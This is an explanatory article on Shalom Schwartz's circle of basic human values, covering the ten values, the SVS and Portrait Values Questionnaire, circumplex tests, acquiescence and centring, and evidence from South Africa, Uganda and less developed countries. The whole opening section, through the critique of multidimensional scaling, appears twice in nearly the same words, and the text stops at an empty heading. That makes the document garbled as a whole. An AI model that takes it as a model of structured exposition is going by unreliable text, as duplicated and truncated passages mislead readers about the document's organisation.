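# How well Schwartz's circle of human values fits people outside student samples and in poorer countries

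## The value circle and the tests of its fit, 1987 to 1994

Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has argued since the late 1980s that people everywhere organise their basic values in the same way. He draws this arrangement as a circle, with compatible values, such as power and achievement, side by side and conflicting values, such as power and concern for all people, opposite each other. Social scientists use his questionnaires to compare individuals, groups and countries, and in the last few years researchers have also given them to language models. These comparisons assume that the circle looks much the same wherever researchers measure it. Schwartz's early tests supported this assumption well, but mostly with university students and school teachers, and researchers still dispute how far it holds for everyone else.

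### Ten values and their order

In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. Security and independence are values under this definition, but thirst and a preference for blue ties are not.

Schwartz built on the work of the American psychologist Milton Rokeach, whose Value Survey of 1973 listed 36 values. Rokeach wanted a list researchers could use to compare any two countries, but he had no theory of what kinds of value there are or which ones conflict. Schwartz started from three problems he thinks every society has to solve: meeting people's bodily and psychological needs, coordinating what they do, and making sure their groups survive. From these he derived ten basic values. Conformity, for instance,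 comes from the need for people in a group to get along. The table lists the values in their order round the circle, so the last value is next to the first on the circle.

| Basic value | Goal | Examples from Schwartz's survey | Higher-order value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism | Understanding and protecting all people, and nature | equality, social justice | self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | helpful, honest | self-transcendence |
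| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | devout, humble | conservation |
| Conformity | Holding back impulses that would upset others or break norms | politeness, obedient | conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | national security, social order | conservation |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | authority, wealth | self-enhancement |
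| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | ambitious, successful | self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | enjoying life | shared by self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | daring, a varied life | openness to change |
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | creativity, freedom | openness to change |

The order of the values comes from what happens when people act on them. Someone who pursues personal success will often pass over people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Tradition conflicts with stimulation because accepting inherited customs leaves less room for novelty. Neighbouring values share a motive. Power and achievement both involve a wish for social superiority, while security and power are both ways of controlling uncertainty. Tradition and conformity are so close that Schwartz puts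 them in one wedge, with tradition on the outside.

The borders between the ten values are a matter of convenience. Schwartz thinks of the circle as a continuum, like a colour wheel, and wrote in 1992 that his partition of it "is arbitrary". Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) quote this remark in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, where they divide the same circle into 19 narrower values. The four higher-order values in the table's last column are a coarser division, and they form two pairs of opposites: openness to change against conservation, and self-transcendence against self-enhancement.

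A circle has no natural top, so turning these two axes by 45 degrees gives another pair that describes the same map equally well. Schwartz labelled this second pair in 2006, according to *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries* (Strack and Dobewall, 2012). If the map is drawn as a square, with self-transcendence at the top left, openness to change at the top right, self-enhancement at the bottom right and conservation at the bottom left, the horizontal direction is the social–person axis. Values that concern other people are on the left, and values that concern one's own outcomes are on the right. The vertical direction is the growth–protection axis, with values that express self-expansion in the top half and values that protect a person against threat and anxiety in the bottom half.

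Both axes correspond to ordinary dilemmas. A woman gets an offer of an exciting, well-paid job abroad, but her aging parents need help and expect their children to stay near. Her stimulation and achievement values favor going, while her benevolence and tradition values favor staying, a conflict along the social–person axis. A man with a secure post and some standing in his town wonders whether to leave it for badly paid work that interests him and that he thinks does some good. Self-direction and universalism favor leaving, while security and power favor keeping the post, a conflict along the growth–protection axis.

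The growth–protection contrast had a precedent in political science. Ronald Inglehart had distinguished materialist values, which stress order and economic stability, from postmaterialist values such as individual freedom and care for the environment. He traced materialist values to experiences of insecurity. Schwartz matches materialist values to security and power, and postmaterialist values to universalism and self-direction. If Inglehart was right about the source of materialist values, this is the axis on which we would expect poverty to matter.

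All of this concerns value structure, meaning how values relate to each other across people. Structure is distinct from value priorities, which are how important each value is. If every adult in a country raised their rating of power by one point, the country's priorities would change, but the correlations between power and the other nine values would not. Two countries with identical average ratings can also have quite different correlations between values. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, report considerable agreement across cultures about which values matter most and least. Because this finding is about priorities, it neither supports nor undermines the circle.

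### The Schwartz Value Survey

Schwartz wrote the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) to measure the ten values. The 1994 version lists 56 value words or phrases, each with a short explanation. Fifty-two represent the ten values, and he added the other four to test whether spirituality forms an eleventh. Respondents rate each item "as a guiding principle in my life" from 7 (of supreme importance) through 3 (important) and 0 (not important) down to −1 (opposed to my values). Before rating a list, they pick the values that matter most and least to them, which gives them some sense of the ends of the scale.

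Rokeach had asked people to rank values. Schwartz preferred ratings because they let people score two values as equally important or reject a value outright. He also thought that people rarely weigh values against each other as precisely as ranking requires. A drawback of ratings is that respondents can call every value important.

The SVS is a demanding questionnaire. Schwartz (2021) notes in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that answering it requires people to have put their values into abstract words and to be able to report on them directly. University students and teachers have practice at this. Schwartz later wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which describes people instead of listing abstract values.

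### What a circle looks like in numbers

If Schwartz is right, people who rate power higher than others do should tend to rate achievement higher too, and the correlation between two values should shrink as the distance between them around the circle grows. Louis Guttman named this pattern the circumplex in 1954. In *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) distinguish two versions of it: the circulant, in which the values are equally spaced, and the quasi-circumplex, in which their order is fixed but their spacing can vary. Schwartz never claimed equal spacing, so the quasi-circumplex is the right model for his theory.

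Here is an invented example with six of the ten values, in their order round the circle.

| | Universalism | Self-direction | Hedonism | Power | Security | Conformity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism | 1 | .46 | .19 | .05 | .15 | .39 |
| Self-direction | | 1 | .41 | .15 | .05 | .18 |
| Hedonism | | | 1 | .42 | .18 | .05 |
| Power | | | | 1 | .43 | .19 |
| Security | | | | | 1 | .44 |
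| Conformity | | | | | | 1 |

The figures come from the formula r = 0.30 + 0.25 cos θ, where θ is the angle between two values on the circle. Neighbouring values are 50 to 69 degrees apart and correlate at about .4. Values two steps apart correlate at .15 to .19, and opposites at .05. The top row shows the correlations with universalism, which fall to their lowest at power, on the far side of the circle, and then rise again towards conformity.

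No correlation in the table is negative, even though universalism conflicts with power in the theory. A circumplex requires only that opposite values correlate less than other pairs do. Changing the 0.30 in the formula to 0.10 would lower the correlation between opposites to −.15, but the order of the correlations, and so the circle, would stay the same.

Multidimensional scaling turns such a table into a map. The program places six points on a plane and moves them until the distances match the correlations as closely as possible, with the pair with the highest correlation closest together and the pairs with the lowest furthest apart. The table above would produce a slightly uneven ring. Schwartz used a version called Smallest Space Analysis, which depends only on the rank order of the correlations, so it works even when all of them are positive.

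Real data produce a map of 56 points, one for each item. To decide whether they formed a circle, Schwartz drew boundaries round clusters of points and then dividing lines between the clusters, looking for wedges that fan out from a common centre. For example, he accepted a region as security if he had classed at least 70% of the items in it in advance as possible expressions of security. At least two judges also searched every map for groupings the theory did not predict.

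Steinmetz and colleagues complain that the procedure has no objective measure of fit, so researchers end up reading the maps subjectively. They also cite 1998 work by Hubert, Arabie and Meulman showing that multidimensional scaling is biased towards producing circles. For both reasons, I treat a neat map as encouraging but not as proof.

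## The value circle and the tests of its fit, 1987 to 1994

Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has argued since the late 1980s that people everywhere organise their basic values in the same way, which he draws as a circle. Compatible values, such as power and achievement, lie side by side, while conflicting values, such as power and concern for all people, lie opposite each other. Social scientists use his questionnaires to compare people, groups and countries, and in the last few years researchers have also given them to language models. Such comparisons assume that the circle is much the same everywhere. Schwartz's early tests supported that assumption well, but mostly with university students and school teachers, and researchers still dispute how far it holds for everyone else.

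### Ten values and their order

In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. Security and independence are values in this sense, but thirst and a preference for blue ties are not.

Schwartz built on the work of the American psychologist Milton Rokeach, whose 1973 Value Survey listed 36 values. Rokeach wanted a list that would let researchers compare any two countries, but he had no developed theory of what kinds of values exist or which ones conflict. Schwartz started from three problems that he thinks every society has to solve: meeting people's biological needs, coordinating their actions, and keeping their groups alive. He derived ten basic values from these problems. Conformity, for instance, comes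 from the need for people in a group to get along. The table lists the values in order round the circle, so the last is next to the first.

| Basic value | Goal | Examples from Schwartz's survey | Higher-order value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism | Understanding and protecting all people, and nature | equality, social justice | self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | helpful, honest | self-transcendence |
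| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | devout, humble | conservation |
| Conformity | Holding back impulses that would upset others or break norms | politeness, obedient | conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | national security, social order | conservation |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | authority, wealth | self-enhancement |
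| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | ambitious, successful | self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | enjoying life | shared by self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | daring, a varied life | openness to change |
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | creativity, freedom | openness to change |

The order of values on the circle comes from what happens when people act on them. Someone who pursues personal success will often pass over people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Accepting inherited customs leaves less room for novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Neighbouring values share a motive. Power and achievement both involve a wish for social superiority, while security and power both involve controlling uncertainty. Tradition and conformity are so close that Schwartz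 puts them in one wedge, with tradition on the outside.

The borders between the ten values are a matter of convenience, because Schwartz thinks of the circle as a continuum. He wrote in 1992 that his own partition of it "is arbitrary", a remark quoted by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, which divides the same circle into 19 narrower values. The four higher-order values in the table's last column divide it more coarsely and form two pairs of opposites: openness to change against conservation, and self-transcendence against self-enhancement.

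A circle has no natural top, so rotating these two axes by 45 degrees gives another pair that describes the same map equally well. According to Strack and Dobewall's *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries* (2012), Schwartz labelled the rotated pair in 2006. The new axes are easiest to see on a square with self-transcendence at the top left, openness to change at the top right, self-enhancement at the bottom right and conservation at the bottom left. The horizontal direction is the social–person axis, with values that concern other people on the left and values that concern one's own outcomes on the right. The vertical direction is the growth–protection axis, with values that express self-expansion in the top half and values that protect a person against threat and anxiety in the bottom half.

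Conflicts along both axes come up in ordinary decisions. Suppose a woman is offered an exciting, well-paid job abroad, but her aging parents need help and expect their children to stay near. She has to weigh stimulation and achievement against benevolence and tradition, which is a conflict along the social–person axis. Or suppose a man with a secure job and some standing in his town is considering giving it up for badly paid work that interests him and that he thinks does some good in the world. He has to weigh self-direction and universalism against security and power, a conflict along the growth–protection axis.

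The growth–protection contrast had a precedent in political science. Ronald Inglehart had distinguished materialist values, which stress order and economic stability, from postmaterialist values such as individual freedom and care for the environment. Schwartz matches materialist values to security and power, and postmaterialist values to universalism and self-direction. Inglehart thought materialist values grow out of experiences of insecurity. If he was right, this is the axis where one would expect poverty to matter.

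All of this concerns value structure, meaning how values relate to each other across people, rather than value priorities, meaning how important each value is. If every adult in a country rated power one point higher, the country's priorities would change, but the correlations between power and the other nine values would not. Two countries with identical average ratings can also have quite different correlations between values. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, report considerable agreement about which values matter most and least, but this finding concerns priorities and neither supports nor undermines the circle.

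### The Schwartz Value Survey

Schwartz wrote the Schwartz Value Survey, or SVS, to measure the ten values. Its 1994 form lists 56 value words or phrases, each with a short explanation. Fifty-two of them represent the ten values, and he added the other four to find out whether spirituality forms an eleventh. Respondents rate each item "as a guiding principle in my life" from 7 (of supreme importance) through 3 (important) and 0 (not important) down to −1 (opposed to my values). Before rating a list, they pick the values that matter most and least to them, so that everyone starts with some sense of where the ends of the scale are.

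Schwartz preferred ratings to rankings because a ranking forces people to choose between values they may consider equally important, and cannot show that someone rejects a value outright. He also thought that people rarely weigh values against each other so precisely in everyday life. The drawback of ratings is that a respondent can call every value important.

The SVS is demanding. Schwartz (2021) notes in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that it assumes people have put their values into abstract words and can report on them directly. University students and teachers have practice at this. Schwartz later wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which uses descriptions of people instead.

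### What a circle looks like in numbers

If Schwartz is right, the correlation between two values should shrink as the distance between them around the circle grows. People who rate power higher than others do, for example, should tend to rate achievement, which is next to it on the circle, higher too. Louis Guttman described this pattern in 1954 and called it a circumplex. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, distinguish two versions of it, the circulant, in which the values are equally spaced, and the quasi-circumplex, in which the order has to hold but the spacing may vary. The quasi-circumplex is the right model for Schwartz's theory because he never claimed equal spacing.

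Here is an invented example with six of the ten values, in their order round the circle.

| | Universalism | Self-direction | Hedonism | Power | Security | Conformity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism | 1 | .46 | .19 | .05 | .15 | .39 |
| Self-direction | | 1 | .41 | .15 | .05 | .18 |
| Hedonism | | | 1 | .42 | .18 | .05 |
| Power | | | | 1 | .43 | .19 |
| Security | | | | | 1 | .44 |
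| Conformity | | | | | | 1 |

The figures come from the formula r = 0.30 + 0.25 cos θ, where θ is the angle between two values. Neighbouring values are 50 to 69 degrees apart and correlate at about .4. Values two steps apart correlate at .15 to .19, and opposite values at .05. Along the top row, the correlation with universalism falls until it reaches power, on the far side of the circle, and then rises again towards conformity.

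No correlation in the table is negative, even though universalism and power conflict. A circumplex requires only that opposite values correlate less than other pairs do. If the 0.30 in the formula were changed to 0.10, the correlation between opposites would drop to −.15, but the order of the correlations, and so the circle, would stay the same.

Multidimensional scaling turns such a table into a map. The program places six points on a plane and moves them until the distances match the correlations as closely as possible, with higher correlations giving shorter distances. The table above would produce a slightly uneven ring. Schwartz used a version called Smallest Space Analysis, which works from the rank order of the correlations, so the map is not affected if all of them are positive.

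A map of real data has 56 points, one for each item, and researchers have to judge whether they form a circle. Schwartz drew boundaries round clusters of points and then dividing lines between the clusters, looking for wedges that fan out from a common centre. He accepted a region as security, for example, if at least 70% of its items were ones he had classed in advance as possible expressions of security. At least two judges also searched every map for groupings the theory did not predict.

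Steinmetz and colleagues complain that objective criteria are hard to apply to such maps, so researchers end up interpreting them subjectively. They also cite Hubert, Arabie and Meulman, who found in 1998 that multidimensional scaling is biased towards showing circles. A neat map is therefore some evidence for the circle, but weaker evidence than it looks.

### Acquiescence and centring

Acquiescence is the tendency to give similar ratings to all items regardless of their content. If many people in a sample rate nearly everything as very important and many others rate everything lower, almost any two values will correlate positively, because people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. Schwartz reports that typically more than 80% of the correlations among his 56 items are positive. He used this to answer Valerie Braithwaite, who had asked people to rate social goals and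 found that a factor for international harmony and equality correlated positively (.12, .23 and .38 in three samples) with a factor for national strength and order. The value circle places these on opposite sides. Schwartz replied that his own measures of universalism and security also correlate weakly and positively in raw form, but negatively once he controls for each person's general level of rating.

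Researchers usually adjust for people's tendency to rate everything high or low by centring, also called ipsatizing, which means subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's answers. Someone who gives power 3, security 5, universalism 6 and self-direction 6 has an average of 5 and centred scores of −2, 0, +1 and +1. Someone who gives 1, 3, 4 and 4 gets the same centred scores, so the two count as having the same priorities. Schwartz thinks this is normally what researchers want, since people act on trade-offs between values. But researchers can't tell from the ratings alone whether a person who marks everything high does so out of habit or cares more about all the values, and centring removes the difference in either case. Strack and Dobewall warn that it also forces some correlations below zero, because each person's centred scores must sum to zero.

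### From two countries to forty-four

Schwartz and Bilsky published the first version of the theory in *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values* (1987). It proposed eight types of value, and all except social power emerged in samples from Germany and Israel. In *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990), they found the same seven types in Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States. Schwartz introduced the ten values in his chapter *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), which drew on data from 20 countries.

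The best-known picture from that stage is a map that averages the first 36 samples. All ten values occupy their own regions on it, in the right order. But averaging makes the theory look better because it cancels out individual countries' peculiarities as well as random noise, and Schwartz says the map should serve only as a prototype. The map was also not a pure test of the theory, because he moved tradition outside conformity after seeing the data.

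By 1994 Schwartz had 97 samples from 44 countries, 25,863 people in all, and a separate map for each sample. Forty-two samples were of university students, 41 of school teachers, 12 of mixed groups of adults and two of adolescents. Most of the samples came from large cities. The range of countries was remarkable for the time, from Nepal and Zimbabwe to Finland, but the range of people within each country was much narrower. Schwartz limits his conclusions to "contemporary literate cultures".

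### What "near-universal" claimed

His strongest claim is that the four higher-order values form two very nearly universal dimensions. Openness to change opposed conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-enhancement opposed self-transcendence in 94. A year later Schwartz and Sagiv, in *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values* (1995), called these "virtually universal, orthogonal dimensions". Orthogonal is a strong word here, because it means that the two run at right angles, so a person's place on one does not predict their place on the other.

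Schwartz was more careful about the ten values. All ten had their own region in only 29% of samples. In 84%, each value had either its own region or one shared with a neighbour, and in 98% at least eight did. Schwartz doesn't count mixing between neighbours as a failure, since values that differ only gradually should mix at the edges.

Schwartz claimed that the exact order of the ten values was a reasonable approximation in the vast majority of samples, but not that it was universal. He counted the "moves", or swaps of neighbouring regions, needed to turn the observed order into the ideal one. For example, an order that puts hedonism between stimulation and self-direction, instead of on the far side of stimulation, is one move from the ideal. The median was 1.7 moves, and ten samples needed none, among them students in Brazil and white adults in South Africa. An order that needs seven or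 more moves is not significantly better than a random one, and only the teachers in Taiwan reached that point. This standard is lenient, since students in India and teachers in Mexico passed with 6.5 moves each.

Schwartz's circle would have been refuted if opposed values had shared a region in many samples, if the order of values had matched the circle no better than chance, or if a rival arrangement had fitted more samples. He looked for a rival and reports that none came close. The procedure could also give a negative result, as it did for spirituality, which formed a region in just 42% of samples even under relaxed rules. Schwartz therefore dropped spirituality from his list of cross-cultural values.

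He also noticed that the fit was somewhat better in Europe and other Western countries than in the Far East and South America. It did not differ between teachers, students and other adults, but only 12 samples were of other adults, compared with 83 of students and teachers, so this is weak evidence of how well the circle fits ordinary adults in poor countries.

### A stricter test

Confirmatory factor analysis relies less on visual judgment. The researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which value and how the correlations among the ten values should weaken with distance around the circle. The program then calculates the correlations this structure implies and compares them with those in the data. A chi-square test shows whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, and fit measures show how large it is.

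In *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis*, Schwartz and Boehnke (2004) were the first to test the circle with this method. They say earlier support for the circle rested on subjective judgments of plots. Their new data came from 10,857 people in 27 countries, divided into two sets of 23 samples. Both sets supported the ten values and a modified quasi-circumplex. Steinmetz and colleagues object that Schwartz and Boehnke pooled the correlations from all 46 samples. Like the averaged map of 1992, pooled correlations can hide a country where the circle fails.

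The structure can look different in single countries. Perrinjaquet and colleagues, in *A Test of the Quasi-Circumplex Structure of Human Values* (2007), studied a French and a Swiss sample. Multidimensional scaling seemed to confirm the structure, but confirmatory methods, which are stricter, did not support it. France and Switzerland are rich countries, so failing the stricter test is not by itself evidence of poverty or poor schooling.

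### Circle, ellipse, line

The map of values can take a range of shapes between a perfect circle and no structure at all. In the ideal case, the four higher-order values are at the corners of the square described earlier, and the map is as tall as it is wide. This means people differ as much in how they weigh growth against protection as in how they weigh social against personal values.

Flattening the square from above turns the circle into an ellipse lying on its side. Self-transcendence, at the top left, moves down towards conservation, at the bottom left, and openness to change, on the right, moves down towards self-enhancement. People who prize equality then tend to prize obedience and national security more than they would on the circle, and people who prize independence also tend to prize wealth. The conflict between growth and protection remains, but it separates people less.

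Strack and Dobewall point out that if growth and protection values no longer conflict, the circle flattens into a line. Self-transcendence and conservation values cluster at one end, and openness to change and self-enhancement values cluster at the other. People then differ only in how much weight they give to others as against themselves.

The measures of 1994 were poorly suited to detecting such a squeeze. On a thin ellipse, openness to change still lies opposite conservation, and self-transcendence opposite self-enhancement, so a judge would mark both of Schwartz's oppositions as present. The two are no longer at right angles, but Schwartz checked only whether they appeared, not the angle between them. The index of moves depends only on the order of the regions, which flattening the map doesn't change. Even the quasi-circumplex, which leaves spacing free, allows neighbouring values to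 lie close together. To find out whether a country has a circle or a thin ellipse, one has to measure the length of the growth–protection axis.

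## The first misfitting samples and a simpler questionnaire, 1994 to 2001

Even a sample that supports the circle usually has some items in the wrong place. "Clean", for example, is a security item in the SVS, but in some country it might land among the conformity items. People there may think of cleanliness as a matter of manners, or their answers may be so inconsistent that the item landed there by chance. In *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values*, Schwartz and Sagiv examined 88 samples from 40 countries to find out how often each of these happens.

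In the average sample, about 16% of the items strayed, or roughly nine out of 56, and one pair of closely related values shared a region. Schwartz and Sagiv then checked whether the same deviations recurred when people answered the survey twice and when samples were split randomly in half. An item that strays in one half but not the other has probably moved by chance. They concluded that about two thirds of the deviations came from unreliable measurement and one third from the culture, which works out to about three culturally caused stray items in an average sample.

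Some of that third may still be error. If most people in a sample misunderstand an abstract term in the same way, the item will fall outside its expected region in both halves of the sample and again at the retest, so the misunderstanding will look like a cultural difference.

How much a deviation matters depends on where it occurs. *The structural organization of human values* (Bilsky and Janik, 2008) treats a merger of two neighbouring values as minor if both belong to the same higher-order value, as power and achievement do. Mergers across higher-order values are more serious. If benevolence items mix with conformity items, for instance, a growth value has merged with a protection value, as one would expect if the circle were flattened.

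According to Strack and Dobewall's summary of Schwartz and Sagiv's results, the number of deviations also varied by region. This is consistent with the better fit Schwartz found in Western countries in 1994. But people in a region with many deviations may be poorer, have less schooling, or speak languages into which the survey translates badly, and comparing regions cannot show which of these explains the deviations.

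### Mixed results in South Africa

The theory seemed to fit South Africa at first. White adults there had produced one of the ten perfect orders of 1994, and *Do Values Share Universal Content and Structure?* (Burgess, Schwartz and Blackwell, 1994) reported two further tests, both with results consistent with the theory. The researchers reanalysed answers to Rokeach's survey from 1,364 people in the country's four main racial groups. They also gave the SVS to skilled workers, administrators and managers, as part of a study of spending, media use and leisure for the Midrand Town Council.

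Both tests were limited. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) criticizes Rokeach's list for leaving out tradition and power values. Those are two of the five values on the protection side of the circle, so the 1,364 people's answers could not show whether all five group together. The Midrand respondents answered the full SVS, but they had skilled or office jobs and probably more schooling than most South Africans.

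The SVS did worse with other people. Schwartz writes that the structures it produced in South Africa and Uganda were much poorer than those he later obtained with a simpler questionnaire. By 2001 he and his co-workers were describing some cultures as "previously beyond" the range of the theory.

Schwartz's explanation is that the survey is too abstract for people with little or no education to answer easily. To rate "social justice", a respondent has to know the phrase, judge how far it guides his or her life, and turn that judgement into a number, then do the same for dozens of other phrases. Someone who can't do this may mark nearly everything as very important, or answer almost at random. The map will then be a poor guide to that person's values, even if they fit the theory.

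The samples collected so far could not show how common this problem was. In his proposal, Schwartz counts 111 undergraduate samples and 74 school teacher samples among those surveyed with the SVS, but only 16 that were representative of a country or a region within one.

### Describing people instead of rating words

The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures the same ten values without mentioning values. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, and respondents say how much that person is like them. One portrait for self-direction begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him", and one for power begins "It is important to him to be rich". Women get the same portraits with "she" and "her".

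| | SVS | PVQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people read | Abstract words and phrases, each with a short explanation | Short descriptions of a person's goals and wishes |
| What they answer | How important is this as a guiding principle in my life? | How much like you is this person? |
| Answer scale | Numbers from −1 to 7 | Six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all" |
| Number of items | 56 in the 1994 version | 20, 29 or 40 in the early versions |

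Some portraits are SVS items in plainer words. "Protecting the environment" became "He strongly believes that people should care for nature", and "pleasure" became a description of a man who finds it important to do things that give him pleasure. Schwartz's team wrote others directly from the definitions of the ten values. They simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. Schwartz has kept the portrait format since then, including in the PVQ-RR, the revised form for 19 values. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the PVQ-RR on more than 53,000 people in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (2021).

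Schwartz deliberately asks respondents to compare the portrait with themselves, rather than themselves with the portrait. He argues that people who start from themselves will think of many traits that aren't in the portrait, and may miss a similarity in values because so much else is different. This argument depends on people knowing much more about themselves than about others. Schwartz presumes this is true of people who see themselves as independent individuals, which he takes to include most Europeans, but he says it may not be true of rural people or immigrants. The easier questionnaire may therefore work differently in some of the populations it was meant to reach, and he suggests testing this with an experiment that reverses the comparison.

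Acquiescence affects answers to the PVQ too, and Schwartz recommends correcting for it as with the SVS.

### Italy, South Africa, Uganda and Israel

In *Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values*, Schwartz, Melech and colleagues (2001) tried the PVQ on representative samples of 5,867 people in Italy and 3,210 in South Africa, as well as on 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 to 14 and 200 Israeli students. They report that the structure of values in Italy, South Africa and Uganda was similar to the one the theory predicts.

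Schwartz reports in his proposal that a few of the ten values did not separate clearly among the Black South Africans in the national sample or among the Ugandan girls. He treats this as a minor exception, since the structure was still much better than the SVS had produced in either country. But the weaker South African result comes from the group that makes up most of the country's population. The national map combines this group with white, Asian and Coloured respondents (Coloured is the South African census term for people of mixed ancestry), so it can look clearer than a map of Black respondents alone.

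Schwartz does not say which values merged in these two groups. A merger of tradition with conformity would hardly weaken the theory, since he already puts them in one wedge, but a merger of universalism with security would be much more damaging because it would combine a growth value with a protection value.

The Israeli students answered both questionnaires, so the researchers could check whether the PVQ measures the same ten values as the SVS. The correlation between the two measures of the same value ranged from .44 for conformity to .70 for stimulation. For every value, this correlation was higher than any with a different value on the other questionnaire. The margin was narrow for hedonism, whose two measures correlated at .50, while hedonism on the SVS correlated at .49 with stimulation on the PVQ. Schwartz reports nearly identical results from students in Germany and eastern Ukraine.

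The PVQ was less precise for several values. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely the items for one value go together (1 is perfect consistency), was .37 for tradition and .48 for conformity, compared with .53 and .63 on the SVS. Schwartz replies that each value has only a few items, chosen to cover different sides of it. Tradition, for example, covers both modesty and following inherited customs, and a modest person need not be devout. A retest of Israeli students gives his reply some support, because their tradition scores were fairly stable, correlating at .81 with their scores two weeks earlier.

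### Age and schooling as outside checks

Schwartz and colleagues also tested the circle indirectly, by correlating the values with people's characteristics and behaviour. If the circle is right, the ten values' correlations with an outside variable, such as age, should rise and fall once around the circle. The table gives Schwartz's figures for the two national samples, with the values in their circular order.

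| Value | Age, Italy | Age, South Africa | Education, South Africa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism | .13 | .14 | .05 |
| Benevolence | .14 | .16 | .13 |
| Tradition | .26 | .21 | −.13 |
| Conformity | .23 | .15 | −.18 |
| Security | .24 | .18 | .11 |
| Power | −.07 | −.11 | −.12 |
| Achievement | −.24 | −.17 | −.04 |
| Hedonism | −.35 | −.29 | .00 |
| Stimulation | −.29 | −.22 | .12 |
| Self-direction | −.16 | −.04 | .17 |

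In both Italy and South Africa, the correlations between age and the values follow the expected wave, with small deviations. Older people give more weight to all five values that concern others and less to all five that concern the self. This is good evidence for the social–person axis, and the two countries look strikingly alike. But it provides very little evidence about the growth–protection axis, because values at both ends of that axis have a similar relation to age. In South Africa, for instance, universalism and security both correlate positively with age.

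Education is more informative. Better-educated South Africans gave more weight to the growth values of universalism, benevolence, self-direction and stimulation, and less to most of the protection values. Schwartz had correctly predicted the results for self-direction, stimulation, conformity and tradition. Security is the exception, because it correlates positively with education (.11) while its neighbours on the circle, conformity and power, correlate negatively. The correlations are all small, and this one may have a local cause. It is still a concern in a country with so much poverty, because security is one of the two values that Schwartz matches to Inglehart's materialism.

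### Was the questionnaire to blame?

The simplest reading of the 2001 results, and a reasonable one, is that the circle had been there all along and the SVS had failed to detect it. If people in South Africa and Uganda organised their values quite differently, an easier questionnaire should have shown that more clearly. Instead, the maps moved closer to the one Schwartz had predicted. The Midrand result also fits this reading, because responses from workers and managers who could probably cope with abstract words had supported the theory even on the SVS.

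But the PVQ is shorter than the SVS as well as less abstract. Schwartz and colleagues used the 29-item version for their correlations with background and behaviour. If 16% of items are misplaced, that is about nine on a map of 56 items but fewer than five on a map of 29. The shorter questionnaire would therefore give a cleaner-looking map even if people understood both equally well. A fair comparison would give both questionnaires to the same people with little schooling and compare maps with equal numbers of items. In the 2001 study, only the Israeli students answered both, and they are the people least likely to find the SVS too hard.

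If confusion only adds random noise to people's answers, it should weaken the correlations between values but preserve the circle's order and proportions. Suppose neighbouring values really correlate at .40 and opposite values at −.40. If half the variation in people's scores is random noise, the observed correlations will be about .20 and −.20. In a sample of 100 people, chance typically moves a correlation by about .10 in either direction, which is enough to put some values in the wrong order, but in a sample of 3,210 it moves one by only about .02.

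Random answering can easily distort the map of a small sample, but it is a weaker explanation for misfit in a large national sample, at least if it affects all items about equally. It also doesn't explain why the growth–protection axis would shrink more than the social–person axis. If poverty or insecurity changes how people's values fit together, one axis could shrink while the other keeps its length. Checking whether a map resembles the prototype is the wrong way to tell these explanations apart, because a flattened circle also has its values in the right order.

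The choice of populations limits the conclusion further. Italy's good result shows that the PVQ works in a national sample, but Italy is a rich country. South Africa is one country, with an unusually large range of incomes and schooling. The Ugandan sample comes from a much poorer country, but girls of 13 and 14 can't represent its adults, most of whom have had to earn a living and many of whom have raised children. The 2001 results show that the circle appears outside groups of students and teachers, but they don't show that it appears in poor countries in general.

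Strack and Dobewall report that a later study compared university students and teachers in 38 countries and found that the SVS fit Schwartz's circle less well in less developed countries. This suggests that abstract wording was not the whole problem, because students and teachers should be able to handle it about equally well in rich and poor countries.

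## Students and teachers in 38 countries, 2008

In *Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures* (2008), Fontaine, Poortinga and two other researchers, including Schwartz, examined whether deviations from the circle were sampling noise or real differences between countries. They used SVS answers from 76 samples, one of students and one of teachers from each of 38 countries.

Schwartz and Sagiv had estimated in 1995 that about a third of items' deviations from their expected positions came from the culture. But counting misplaced items can't show whether they follow a pattern. If items shift in the same direction in all poor countries, the cause is probably something those countries have in common, but if the direction differs from country to country, each country needs its own explanation.

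### Comparing countries with each other

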